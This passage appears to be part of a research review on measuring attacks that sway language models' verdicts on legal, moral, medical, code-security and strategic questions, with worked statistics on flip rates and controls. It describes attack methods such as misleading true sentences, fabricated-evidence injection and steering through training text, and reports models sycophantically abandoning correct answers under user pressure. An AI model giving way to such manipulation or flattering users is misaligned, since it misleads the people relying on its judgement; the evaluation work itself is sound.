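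For hard cases, the most obvious substitute for an answer key is the court's ruling, so that an attack succeeds if it moves the model's verdict away from that ruling. This measure can be badly misleading when the court was mistaken. In 1896, the US Supreme Court upheld racial segregation in *Plessy v. Ferguson*, and in 1954 it rejected segregation in public schools. A tester in 1900 who used the Court's rulings as her key would have counted an attack as successful if it led a model to conclude that segregation was unlawful. A model may also remember the rulings in famous cases from its training data, and an attack might then interfere with that memory without affecting the model's legal reasoning.

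### Moral disagreement

No court settles moral questions, and even careful people can keep disagreeing about them. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls argued that reasonable people can reach different moral conclusions because the evidence may be complex, they may weigh the same considerations differently, and their life experience affects how they weigh them.

In his 1956 paper *Essentially Contested Concepts*, the philosopher W. B. Gallie traced some disputes to the concepts involved. Two people may both value democracy and agree on its best-known examples, but one may think it mainly means voting governments out and the other that it requires citizens to take an active part. A more precise definition would not end their argument, because they are arguing about which definition to adopt.

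Neither account shows that moral questions lack true answers, and Rawls did not claim that they do. Moral realists, who think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes, say that disagreement proves little. Dworkin noted that historians are unsure whether Richard III murdered the princes in the Tower, yet nobody concludes that the question has no answer. He also suggested that slavery might be unjust "just because slavery is unjust", and not because people think so or have conventions against it, though he did not try to prove in that essay that moral facts exist. If realists are right, an attack that replaces a true moral verdict with a false one does real damage, even when a panel of experts is evenly divided and cannot detect it.

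A tester can build a partial answer key by keeping only the questions on which nearly all experts agree, and counting an attack as successful if the model departs from their view. This would exclude many of the best-known dilemmas. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey of philosophers, about 63% favoured diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, and about 13% opposed it. About 22% favoured pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, and about 56% opposed it. Requiring 90% agreement would remove both questions and leave mostly easy ones, on which a model may be harder to sway.

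Experts can also agree and be wrong. For much of the twentieth century, doctors commonly blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid, until research in the 1980s showed that a bacterium causes most of them. A model that disagreed with doctors in 1970 would have lost marks for a better answer. Consulting more experts would not have helped. Qian and He show that an upper limit on a checker's sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent judgements, so four times as many judgements halve the limit. More judgements give a better estimate of what this kind of judge thinks on average, but they cannot remove a bias that the judges share.

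People may disagree about what verdict a model has given. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026), two people sorted 100 free-form replies to personal dilemmas into five categories, such as blaming the narrator, blaming the other party or blaming both. They agreed on 66.1% of the replies, and on 88.7% when the only question was whether the reply blamed the narrator at all. The sample deliberately included many ambiguous replies, so agreement on ordinary ones may be higher. A tester who counts changed verdicts will therefore get a more reliable count with two broad categories than with five narrow ones, but will miss smaller shifts of blame.

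Testers can also accept disagreement and compare the model with the whole range of human answers. If 60% of people surveyed think that a certain promise is still binding, the tester can ask the model many times and see whether it says so in about 60% of its replies. An attack that raises that figure to 90% succeeds, because it moves the model away from the human distribution. But a survey records opinions, and in a society that approved of slavery, an attack would have counted as a success if it made a model condemn slavery.

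The comparison can also miss a harmful attack. For example, a model might side with the tenant in half of a set of eviction disputes before an attack makes it side with whoever is asking. If half of the users are tenants, the model still favours tenants 50% of the time, even though the attack has changed many verdicts and made all of them useless as advice.

### Strategic decisions and their results

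Some strategic questions have exact answers. Computer scientists proved in 2007 that checkers ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake. In a solved position, a tester can check whether an attack has made a model choose a losing move. A decision about what to offer in a negotiation or whether to enter a market can't be checked this way, because the result may come years later and depends partly on luck. The tester also can't see what would have happened under a different decision.

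A tester can still use later outcomes as a substitute for a key. An attack succeeds if the model's advice under attack leads to worse results than its ordinary advice does. To see how misleading a single result can be, suppose that the model's ordinary negotiating plan succeeds 60% of the time and its plan under attack succeeds 50% of the time. If the tester tries each plan once, independently, there are three possible findings:

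- The ordinary plan does better, with a probability of $0.6 \times 0.5 = 30\%$.
- The plan under attack does better, with a probability of $0.5 \times 0.4 = 20\%$.
- Both plans succeed or both fail, with a probability of 50%.

The tester would therefore learn nothing half the time, and a fifth of the time she would conclude that the attack had improved the advice. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, she would need nearly 400 negotiations with each plan, and few real decisions repeat that many times under similar enough conditions.

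A simulation solves part of the problem, because the tester can run the same negotiation hundreds of times with and without the attack. But the results depend on how well the simulated opponent imitates a real one. If the simulated opponent accepts any confident demand, for example, an attack that makes the model more aggressive will look like an improvement.

### The excess flip rate

A tester without an answer key can check whether a model's answer changes when it should not, for example when a dilemma is reworded in a way that has no bearing on the verdict. However, models often change their verdicts without any attack, so counting every change under attack would exaggerate the attack's effect.

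The excess flip rate is the share of answers changed by an attack minus the share changed by a harmless rewording. Suppose an attack changes the model's answers to 30% of dilemmas, and a harmless rewording of the same dilemmas changes 22%. The excess flip rate is

$$30\% - 22\% = 8 \text{ percentage points}$$

If 30 of 100 dilemmas changed under the attack and 22 changed under the rewording, the excess is 8. This is the smallest number that could have changed under the attack but not under the rewording, not an exact count of those that changed because of the attack. If all 22 dilemmas that changed under the rewording also changed under the attack, then 8 changed under the attack alone. If the two groups do not overlap, all 30 did.

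An excess of 8 points may also be due to chance. If 15 of the 100 dilemmas changed under both conditions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 17 points. With 1,000 dilemmas and the same proportions, it would run from about 5 to 11.

The attack and the rewording also need the same number of attempts, because repeating either one changes more answers. Ten independent rewordings that each change 22% of answers would change about 92% of them at least once.

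*Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the figures needed to calculate this excess. The researchers started with about 24,000 decisions, including moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between personal obligations. They rewrote the scenarios to emphasise values that favoured the option the model had not chosen, while trying to keep the facts the same. They also wrote ordinary paraphrases as a control. The table shows the percentage of decisions that changed under the value-based framing minus the percentage that changed under the paraphrases. The paper does not report this difference.

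| Decisions | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 38.0 − 14.3 = 23.7 | 33.4 − 12.4 = 21.0 | 42.6 − 13.1 = 29.5 |
| Medical triage | 58.0 − 26.4 = 31.6 | 48.0 − 28.3 = 19.7 | 45.0 − 34.0 = 11.0 |
| Supreme Court cases | 39.9 − 18.5 = 21.4 | 41.5 − 25.0 = 16.5 | 49.2 − 19.5 = 29.7 |
| Conflicts of obligation | 40.2 − 16.5 = 23.7 | 35.2 − 29.0 = 6.2 | 55.2 − 28.0 = 27.2 |

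The paraphrase control makes a large difference for Mistral. Framing changed 33.4% of its decisions on moral dilemmas and 35.2% on conflicts of obligation. Paraphrases alone changed 29.0% of its decisions on conflicts of obligation, so framing added only 6.2 points there, compared with 21.0 points on moral dilemmas. Without the control, a tester would think Mistral was about equally easy to sway on both.

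Hwang and colleagues also tried making the description of one option more vivid. This changed between 8.6% and 17.4% of decisions on average, depending on the model, but paraphrases changed at least as many. Without the paraphrases as a control, vivid wording would have looked like a moderately effective attack. All three models in these comparisons are small and date from 2024 or earlier, although the researchers report similar patterns in larger and closed models.

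### Which rewordings are harmless

The excess flip rate depends on the rewording that the tester treats as harmless. In one example from Hwang and colleagues, a post "with harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate". They count this as a change of framing that keeps the facts the same, and a model-based check generally rated the facts as well preserved. But the new version arguably leaves out the claim that the post is harmful, so a model that changes its decision may just be responding to different information.

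Results from van Nuenen and Sachdeva show how much the choice of control can matter. They gave four models 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and altered the dilemmas in several ways. Small edits, such as changing the weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts. Short persuasive additions, such as a claim that friends approved, changed 10.8%. Retelling the story from another point of view, or without the forum's usual language, changed 24.3%. The excess for the persuasive additions is 3.3 percentage points if the small edits are the control, but −13.5 points if the retold stories are.

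Neither control is obviously the right one. Who tells the story should not affect who was at fault, which is a reason to treat the retelling as harmless. But a first-person narrator has an interest in the verdict, so a careful reader might trust that account less than a neutral report of the same events.

A tester also needs to know how often verdicts change when the wording stays the same. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva report a noise floor of 8.3%, the share of dilemmas on which a model did not give the same verdict in all three runs, and conclude that the small edits had little effect beyond this noise. But this comparison overstates the noise, because when one verdict out of three differs, the whole dilemma counts towards the 8.3%, even though only a third of the replies departed from the model's usual verdict. A single reply therefore departed from it about 2.8% of the time, and a fresh reply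 might do so slightly more often. The 7.5% for small edits is also a rate for single replies, so some of the edits probably did change the verdict.

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) uses a better-matched baseline in a study of ethical decisions in medicine. It compares replies to both altered and identical prompts with the majority decision from repeated runs. Three leading models departed from their majority decision 3% of the time on identical prompts and less than 9% of the time on paraphrases, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the researchers reversed the ethical content of a case, the models changed their decisions far more often. That test matters because a model that gives the same answer to everything would also have a very low flip rate.

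*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested whether paraphrasing a scenario changes what a model chooses to protect first, such as a dog or a watercolour painting left out in the rain. Two judges checked every paraphrase, and both had to agree that it kept the original meaning and the constraints of the task, was natural English and differed substantially in wording. Across 262 pairs of prompts, paraphrasing did not reliably change how often four models put the dog or its equivalent first. This is good evidence that the average was stable, but individual choices could have changed in opposite directions and cancelled out.

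The choice of dilemmas also affects flip rates. In the Reddit study, 50.6% of verdicts that blamed everyone changed under the alterations, compared with 8.9% of those that blamed only the other party. A test with many evenly balanced dilemmas will therefore have a higher flip rate than one with clear cases, even if the attack and the model are the same.

### Consistent but easily led

A model can be very consistent under one kind of irrelevant change and still be easy to influence in other ways. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports on a model trained to argue about moral questions, with rewards based on its own assessments. After training, its verdicts stayed consistent when researchers reordered the material. A tester who checked only the effect of order would conclude that training had made the model's moral judgement more robust.

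Other tests gave less favourable results. The researchers described conflicts from each side's perspective and measured how often the model agreed with whichever side was telling the story. This rate hardly changed, from 45.3% before training to 44.0% after. The model also accepted a user's framing of a question more often after training, up from 5.2% to 7.5%. The increase was larger when a separate judge model rated the replies, at 4.3 points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 7.0), although the two judges flagged very different numbers of replies.

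The researchers also gave the untrained model a few worked examples in its prompt. Even arbitrary examples made it more consistent under reordering, but it still sided with the narrator from both perspectives 48.8% of the time. Carefully chosen examples reduced this to 26.8%. A low flip rate under reordering is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist an attack that works through framing or flattery.

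### Persuasion by reasons

An attacker might also change a model's verdict with a good argument. Suppose a model advises that a landlord may evict a tenant, and the tenant then points out that the landlord never gave the notice the contract requires. The model should then change its advice. Counting that change as a successful attack would penalise models for responding to good arguments, and a model that ignored all new arguments would get the best score.

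Persuasion by reasons changes a verdict through relevant evidence or arguments, while manipulation works through something irrelevant to the question, such as flattery, repetition or an insistent tone. Real messages often combine the two. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva point out that their persuasive additions mix possible new evidence with rhetoric. If a narrator reports that everyone he asked thinks he overreacted, this may be weak evidence that he did, but it also puts social pressure on the model.

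The direction of a change matters too. In one dilemma, a man had tried to discourage his girlfriend from drinking caffeinated tea, which made her anxious. Most of the models at first blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced his question about whether he was at fault with a statement that he had done nothing wrong, three of the four models changed their verdict and blamed him. None of these changes would have helped an attacker who wanted the man cleared, but a simple count of changed verdicts would record three successes. If an attack has a target verdict, the tester should count only changes towards that verdict, and subtract only the changes towards it that harmless rewording produces.

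To separate reasons from manipulation, a study could vary them independently. Some versions of a dilemma would contain a new argument in neutral language, some would contain only pressure, and some would contain both or neither. Here are some invented results, showing the share of verdicts that change:

| | Neutral wording | Added pressure |
|---|---|---|
| No new argument | 22% | 30% |
| New argument | 35% | 41% |

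The argument alone raises the rate by 13 points, which may be reasonable. Pressure alone raises it by 8 points, or by 6 when the argument is present. The tester should attribute only the effect of the pressure to the attack. Reporting the full 19-point difference between the first and last cells would more than double the attack's apparent strength.

Researchers can also test whether a model is responding to the argument by changing the facts so that the argument no longer applies. For example, they could keep the tenant's complaint about notice but add a document showing that the landlord gave notice on time. A model that follows the reasoning should now reject the complaint. If it changes its verdict as often as before, the content of the argument probably had little to do with the change. Experts could also rate the strength of each argument without knowing whether it changed the model's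 verdict, though on contested questions they may also disagree about which arguments are strong.

If the tenant cites a court ruling that does not exist, the model may reason well from it and still give bad advice. A tester should count this as a successful attack, because the attacker got the verdict he wanted by deception. But she should record false evidence separately from pressure, since a model that can resist pressure may still have no way to check whether the ruling is real.

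## Attacks that change judgements in medicine, security, law, ethics and strategy

Researchers have changed models' answers about medical studies, computer code, court cases and moral questions by adding a misleading sentence, a one-sided argument or a user's objection. The models were permitted to answer these questions, so the attacks did not have to overcome a refusal. A model that resists these attacks in one subject often changes its answers in another, so the attack success rate in one subject poorly predicts the rate in others.

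A limited search found no study that applied the same attack to both mathematics and contested questions under matched conditions. The closest comparison used arithmetic problems and everyday moral situations on which most people agree.

### One misleading but true sentence

In *The One-Pixel of Reasoning*, Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether adding one sentence could overturn a correct judgement. They used 1,000 questions from PubMedQA, which ask what a biomedical abstract supports, and 1,000 pieces of code from PrimeVul, half of which contain a security flaw. Both sets have reference answers.

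GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, wrote up to ten sentences for each question. Each sentence was meant to be true according to the source and to cast doubt on one step from the evidence to the conclusion, without stating the wrong answer. The researchers kept the original evidence in place and tried the sentences one at a time on questions that the target model had answered correctly. They counted a success if any sentence led to a wrong answer.

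In one case, Luna correctly judged that some code was vulnerable because an attacker could inject HTML through it. After reading an accurate note that one operation in the code stayed within its memory buffer, Luna changed its verdict to safe, with a stated confidence of 0.98, although the note had nothing to do with the HTML flaw. Advocates and negotiators can similarly mislead people by stressing a true fact that does not settle the issue.

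| Models | Medicine: normal accuracy | Medicine: attack success rate | Code: normal accuracy | Code: attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight closed models | 71.4% | 57.8% | 64.0% | 51.9% |
| Ten open models | 64.9% | 66.8% | 54.4% | 93.1% |

The published results give only weak evidence that models vulnerable to this attack on medicine are also vulnerable on code. Across all 18 models, the correlation between the two attack success rates (ASRs), calculated from those results, is 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.16 to 0.69. Much of this correlation comes from the gap between closed and open models, as it is −0.19 among the closed models and 0.06 among the open ones. Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, had the second-lowest ASR on medicine, at 48.7%, but an ASR of 97.2% on code.

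The open models' ASRs on code all lie between 80% and 100%, a range so narrow that a correlation would be hard to detect. A harder version of the attack, in which Luna had to choose one sentence without seeing how the target responded to any of the candidates, largely avoids this problem. Hu and colleagues list results for ten models under this version. The ASR ranged from 26.8% to 56.7% on medicine and from 20.5% to 83.1% on code, and the correlation between the two subjects was about −0.05. Ten models are too few for a precise estimate, but the high ASRs on code do not seem to be the main reason for the weak relationship.

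### Lucky guesses in code security

The code results are hard to interpret because many models could barely do the task. Half of the code samples are vulnerable, so random guessing would get 50% right, and the open models averaged 54.4%. If a model's correct answer was a guess, an attack that changes it has not overturned a judgement in any useful sense.

A simple model of guessing shows how serious this could be. Suppose that a model knows the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses the rest by tossing a coin. Its accuracy is then

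$$k + \frac{1-k}{2}$$

An accuracy of 54.4% gives $k = 8.8\%$. The other 45.6 percentage points would be lucky guesses, which would make up about 84% of the model's correct answers. For the closed models, with an accuracy of 64.0%, lucky guesses would make up about 56% of correct answers.

If a model guessed at random between two answers on each attempt, it would give at least one wrong answer in ten attempts about 99.9% of the time, even if the added sentences had no effect. This may explain part of the 93.1% ASR, but it does not fit every model. GPT-4.1 mini was right about 54.0% of the code samples, close to the average for the open models, yet its ASR was only 39.8%. GPT-4.1 was right about 68.2% and had an ASR of 82.8%. A model can score near 50% and still give consistent answers, for example by calling nearly every sample vulnerable.

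To separate guessing from persuasion, a tester could ask each question ten more times without an attack and count how often a correct answer turns into a wrong one. Hu and colleagues ran a related control on 100 questions per subject, with Luna as both attacker and target and three sentences per question. Averaged over the two subjects, the real attack succeeded 26.5 percentage points more often than neutral restatements of the same evidence and 22.0 points more often than sentences aimed at an unimportant step in the reasoning. Luna therefore responded to the content of the sentences, but the part of the ASR due to their content may be much smaller than the headline figures.

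### How one sentence could be enough

Hu and colleagues also give a mathematical account of why a small qualification might change an answer. Suppose a model assigns each possible answer a score, and the correct answer leads its rival by $\gamma$. One inference from the evidence contributes $d$ to that lead. If a sentence weakens the inference by a fraction $t$, the remaining lead is

$$\gamma - d\,t$$

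If the lead is 2 and the inference contributes 5, the answer changes once the sentence weakens the inference by more than 40%. With a lead of 4, the sentence would have to weaken it by more than 80%. This idealised account assumes that scores are additive and that the sentence affects only one inference. The researchers did not measure these quantities inside the models.

Attacks should probably work best where a model rates two answers almost equally. Testers have to measure how firm the model's own answer is, because a model can answer a question the same way almost every time even when people are evenly divided on it.

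### Debate among several models

Hu and colleagues tested whether a team of three models would catch a misleading sentence that had changed one model's answer. The teams consisted of Luna, Microsoft's Phi-4 and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. All three had answered the chosen questions correctly before the attack changed Luna's answer. The researchers then showed the added sentence to the whole team and had the models debate. They selected cases so that half of the teams had a correct majority before the debate and half had a wrong one.

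Debate turned 23.7% of the correct decisions into wrong ones and corrected only 4.7% of the wrong ones, raising the share of wrong decisions from 50.0% to 59.5%. Errors rose in both subjects, to 60.7% in medicine and 57.2% in code. The researchers suggest that the models reinforced each other's mistake because they had all read the same sentence and had no independent evidence.

The starting error rate of 50% was an experimental choice. If only 20% of teams started out wrong and the same rates applied, errors would rise to about 38%. Debate would reduce errors only if more than about 83% of teams started out wrong. Groups in which some members never see the misleading sentence might do better.

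### Fabricated evidence

An attacker can also invent evidence. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLM Viewpoints through Fabricated Evidence Injection*, collected 301 statements expressing stereotypes and 428 misleading statements about brands, medicine, politics and personal well-being. They had a smaller model add false support, such as invented statistics, to each statement, and placed the result in the target model's input with a related question. GPT-4o then scored how far the reply supported the statement, from 1 for contradiction to 10 for full support.

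The table gives mean scores on questions directly about the statement, calculated from the published results for GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. The attack columns differ only in which model wrote the false evidence.

| Subject | No attack | Evidence by GPT-4o mini | Evidence by a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes, seven categories | 1.9 | 7.5 | 9.0 |
| Claims about brands | 2.5 | 9.0 | 9.5 |
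| Medical misinformation | 2.6 | 7.5 | 9.0 |
| Political misinformation | 1.5 | 7.8 | 8.9 |
| Psychological manipulation | 1.4 | 7.3 | 7.2 |

The attack worked in every category, with fairly small differences between categories. The choice of writer affected the scores about as much as the category did. A different writer raised the medical score from 7.5 to 9.0 but barely changed the score for psychological manipulation.

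The attack instructed the models to argue for the viewpoint as well as giving them false evidence, so these scores do not show that the evidence persuaded them. A model could score 9 by following the instruction and ignoring the evidence. To measure the effect of the evidence, a tester would compare this attack with a version that has only the instruction and a version that has only the evidence. Also, most of the statements are false or prejudiced, so the results give little information about questions on which informed people disagree.

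### Steering through training text

Training text can also shift a model's answers. In *Implicit Reasoning Steering via Concept Chaining*, Ye, Chavan and colleagues (2026) chose multiple-choice questions on which the answers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, varied from one attempt to the next. They picked a target answer for each question and trained the model on short paragraphs that indirectly linked the question's subject to that answer.

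The model then chose the target on 33.1% of questions in BoolQ, 33.5% in WinoGrande and 22.7% in ARC-Challenge, three benchmarks that were not used to develop the method. BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about a passage, WinoGrande has sentences with two possible completions, and ARC-Challenge has school science questions, usually with four options. Because the science questions usually have more options, the lower rate on them does not mean that science is harder to attack. Comparing the benchmarks would require knowing how often the model already preferred the target before training.

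In the main experiment, on five other benchmarks, the model chose the target 30.0% of the time after training on these paragraphs and 25.3% after training on questions that merely called for similar reasoning. The indirect links seem to have added only about 5 points.

The researchers trained the model on new paragraphs for each new benchmark, so the results suggest that their way of writing the paragraphs works in several subjects. The results do not show that text about one subject changes answers in another.

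### When a user disagrees

Users often change a model's answer just by objecting to it. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of its own assessment. According to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), Laban and colleagues found that ten models, tested on seven tasks, changed an average of 46% of their answers when asked whether they were sure.

Rates also differ between school subjects. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) reports that models acting as tutors gave in to students' misconceptions most often in chemistry (17.5%) and economics (16.9%), and least often in biology (10.4%). However, the models that judged the replies disagreed on 15.2% of the economics cases and 8.6% of the biology cases. Within each subject, a few families of misconceptions accounted for most of the sycophancy, so a different choice of misconceptions might change how the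 subjects rank.

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, made a much better-controlled comparison, using the same objections on arithmetic and moral questions. In each test, they replayed a conversation in which a model had already given an answer, added one line from the user and asked for a final answer. The control deleted only the user's line. They measured the line's effect as the share of answers that changed with it minus the share that changed without it. This is close to the excess flip rate, except that the control deletes text instead of rewording it.

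Each of the 240 moral questions briefly described an everyday act, such as pouring water on an open wound to clean it, and the model had to classify the act as wrong or acceptable. Each arithmetic problem applied a rule to two numbers over many rounds, and the model had to determine whether one of them ended up above or below a threshold. Eleven recent closed models answered the moral questions, and six of them also did the arithmetic.

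### The same objection in arithmetic and morality

The researchers first measured how consistent each model's answers were. They asked every moral question 21 times and classed it as close to the model's tipping point if at least four answers differed from the rest. They then compared how the model responded to these questions and to arithmetic problems on which it was similarly unsure when the user stated the opposite view fairly confidently.

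On the unsettled moral questions, this line changed GPT-5 mini's answers by 65.1 percentage points more than the control did. On the arithmetic, the effect was only about 4 points, which is 60.9 points smaller. The gap between the two tasks was 64.9 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google model. An arithmetic test alone would have made GPT-5 mini look almost immune to a user's opinion, but this line changed its answers more than any other model's over the full set of moral questions.

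Other models did not show the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 5 moved by 91.7 points on unsettled moral questions, although there were only ten of these, and still moved by 45.8 points on arithmetic. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved by 68 to 75 points on arithmetic but by only 13.1 points on average over all the moral questions. The two figures for Haiku are not directly comparable, because it gave the same answer every time to most of the moral questions. Huang and Zhang conclude that a large effect on moral questions does not predict whether the effect on arithmetic will be large or small.

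The main statistical tests were chosen after a first look at the data, which makes chance findings more likely. The gaps for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash are so large that chance is unlikely to explain them. Six models are too few to estimate how strongly the two subjects are related across models in general.

One reason for the differences may be that a model can redo a calculation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often reworked arithmetic problems when a user challenged its answers. It showed its calculations in 15% of replies in the control, and in 70% to 91% under four of the six polite objections. Between 85% and 94% of those replies ended with the right answer. When the user stated a contrary opinion, Sonnet changed its wrong answers 51.1 percentage points more often than its correct ones, so the pressure mostly improved its accuracy.

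Haiku 4.5, by contrast, changed its correct answers more often than its wrong ones, by 16.5 points. In one conversation, the final number was 87 and the threshold was 93.5, and Haiku correctly answered that the number was smaller. After the user said he was fairly confident that it was larger, Haiku's reply mentioned a recalculation, showed none and gave the result as 94. A flip rate that ignored whether answers were correct would have counted Sonnet's corrections and Haiku's errors the same way.

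Written reasons also seemed to protect arithmetic answers better than moral ones. When the researchers gave Sonnet 4.6 a full correct derivation as its earlier answer, pressure shifted its answers by 4 to 6 points, compared with 17 to 32 points when the earlier answer gave just the result. On moral questions, adding a model's own reasons to its verdict reduced the effect of a contrary opinion by an average of 3.1 points. That average includes some models that had hardly moved in the first place, and among those with more room to improve, the reduction was 6.3 points. The protection did not clearly appear on a fresh set of arithmetic problems, so the contrast is tentative.

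### Why the wording must stay the same

Huang and Zhang used two main kinds of objection, in which the user either stated the opposite verdict or only challenged the answer. On the moral questions, models that gave way to one stated opinion usually gave way to the others, with an average rank correlation of 0.82. The correlation among the polite challenges was 0.88, but the average correlation between stated opinions and challenges was −0.01.

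GPT-5 mini moved by 38.1 points when the user stated a contrary opinion and by 4.7 points when the user said that the answer did not seem right. Haiku 4.5 moved by 13.1 and 21.7 points respectively. If a tester challenged a model's arithmetic without stating an answer, but challenged its moral judgements by stating an opinion, the results could differ widely even if the subject made no difference.

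The form of the reply also had an effect. When models had to answer yes or no, pressure pushed many of them towards "no", whichever way the question was phrased. In one phrasing, "no" meant the act was acceptable, and in the other it meant the act was wrong. In a test that used only one phrasing, this preference for "no" could easily look like a change of moral judgement.

The strongest models barely changed their answers to moral questions in response to any of these lines. Claude Opus 5's answers did not change measurably when the user stated a contrary opinion, and GPT-6 Astra changed its usual answer in only 2 of 24,000 replays. Results so close to zero cannot show whether weakness in one subject transfers to another. A single sentence of disagreement is also a weak attack, and stronger ones might still reveal large differences between these models' weakness in arithmetic and in ethics.

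The moral questions also do not meet the definition of contested, because they come from a collection in which people largely agreed on the verdicts. A model's uncertainty about a case does not mean that informed people disagree about it. The experiment compares arithmetic with everyday moral judgement, so it does not show how the same models would respond to questions about euthanasia or a disputed promise.

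### Contested topics on which models take sides

A model's answers to contested questions are not necessarily easy to sway, as *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) illustrates. The study told a model that the user held a certain view, asked for its opinion, and then repeated the test with the opposite view to see whether the model would follow the user by agreeing with both.

The model agreed with cat lovers in every trial and with dog lovers in 95%. It agreed with only one side on whether the Earth is flat or round. On vegetarianism, a contested moral topic, it agreed with one stance in 85% of trials and never with the other. On remote work, it agreed with one stance in every trial and with the other in 10%. The model seems to have followed the user mainly on matters of taste and to have strongly favoured one side on some contested topics.

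Each rate comes from about 20 trials, and stating a view at the start differs from attacking an answer the model has already given. The results still fit the idea that the firmness of the model's own answer matters more than whether people disagree.

### Arguments in disputed court cases

*MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (2024) placed a hostile model in debates about four sets of questions. One set, from the legal reasoning benchmark LegalBench, concerned issues before the US Supreme Court. The others covered medicine, common misconceptions and general knowledge. All four sets have reference answers, so the results can be compared across subjects, but they cannot show how the attack would affect a disputed point of law.

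*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested 20 language model configurations on 15 appeals that had divided the judges, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. The researchers gave each configuration the facts and the central legal issue and asked which side should win. They treated neither outcome as correct, because experienced judges had supported each side.

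In the main experiment, the deciding model also read an argument for each side, written by two different models acting as advocates. Every advocate argued for both sides over the course of the experiment, so if the quality of the arguments made no difference, each should have won about half the time. The researchers measured how far the results departed from this. If two advocates won $m_1$ and $m_2$ of $n$ cases against each other, the measure is

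$$\frac{|m_1 - m_2|}{2n}$$

An advocate that wins 75 of 100 cases gives a value of 0.25. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and 91% of the time, depending on the deciding model. Every configuration was persuadable to some degree.

A model that decides almost at random will favour neither advocate, so its low value can look like resistance to persuasion. GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning had one of the lowest average values, but swapping the order of the two arguments changed 57.8% of its decisions.

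### One-sided legal arguments

The researchers then showed each model an argument for only the side it had decided against. In one version, the model saw the case afresh with this argument. In the other, it also saw its earlier decision as part of a conversation. The table gives some of the results, and its no-argument column shows how often a model departed from its most common verdict when it read only the facts and the legal issue.

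| Model and setting | Departed from usual verdict, no argument | Changed after one-sided argument | Changed when also shown its earlier decision | Changed when two arguments swapped order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, more thinking | 8% | 7% | 10% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 7% | 17% | 11% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more thinking | 3% | 11% | 55% | 18% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no thinking | 10% | 29% | 88% | 23% |
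| DeepSeek 3.1, reasoning | 12% | 74% | 46% | 24% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 6% | 93% | 69% | 26% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 28% | 82% | 77% | 58% |

A one-sided argument changed between 7% and 93% of decisions, depending on which of the 20 configurations was tested. The average was about 14% for the six configurations of large closed models and 73% for the other fourteen. Every configuration judged the same 15 disputed appeals, so the lack of an accepted answer did not make every model easy to persuade. Most of the models had a settled verdict on the cases, and without any argument they gave their usual verdict between 71% and 97% of the time.

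The argument may have had no effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro. If a model gives its usual verdict on a case 92% of the time, two independent runs will disagree about 15% of the time ($2 \times 0.92 \times 0.08$). Gemini's changes of 7% and 10% are smaller than that. Qwen3-32B's 93% is far too large to be noise.

Showing a model its earlier decision made the DeepSeek and Qwen models in the table less likely to change it, as if the decision had anchored them, but raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate from 11% to 55%. Suttle and Lillis attribute the increase to sycophancy, because in a conversation the argument appears to come from the user. The legal issue and the argument were the same, so the format alone changed the rate by 44 points. Comparing arithmetic in a conversation with law in a single prompt could therefore mistake a large effect of format for a difference between domains.

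Haiku 4.5 was tested in both this study and the one by Huang and Zhang, and it gave way easily in conversations about arithmetic and about disputed appeals. One model is too little evidence for a link between the subjects, though the results might suggest a general weakness to pressure from users. The kind of pressure also differed, since the user gave reasons in the legal tests but only an opinion in the arithmetic tests.

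These legal rates are not attack success rates in the usual sense, because the models were supposed to consider the arguments. Some evidence suggests that legal content affected the outcomes. When an advocate model argued against itself, the version that had seen a summary of the arguments from the real case won more often in all eight tests, though usually by a small margin.

Order effects are easier to call errors, because which side a judge reads first should not matter. Swapping the order changed between 11% and 58% of decisions, usually well above the variation in decisions made without any arguments. But two repeated runs can disagree with each other more often than either differs from the usual verdict, so simply subtracting that variation probably overstates the effect of order.

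The effect of an advocate's quality also varied within law, differing significantly between the three jurisdictions in 13 of 40 tests. Chance alone would produce about two such differences. With only five cases from each jurisdiction, the choice of cases may explain this variation. Predicting a model's behaviour in another area of law from these 15 appeals would be risky, and predicting it from results on arithmetic tasks would be riskier.

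### Moral dilemmas without a key

The framing study by Hwang and colleagues directly compares moral dilemmas with other decisions that require judgement. After adjustment for the effect of ordinary paraphrases, framing changed Qwen2.5 7B's judgements the most of the three models on moral dilemmas but the least on medical triage. Ranking these models by their results on medicine would therefore have given the wrong order for ethics, even though both subjects involve value judgements and the method was the same.

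Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that 37.9% of their dilemmas from Reddit kept the same verdict under small edits but changed verdict when the story was told from a different point of view. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) reports high flip rates when researchers used appeals to authority on moral scenarios.

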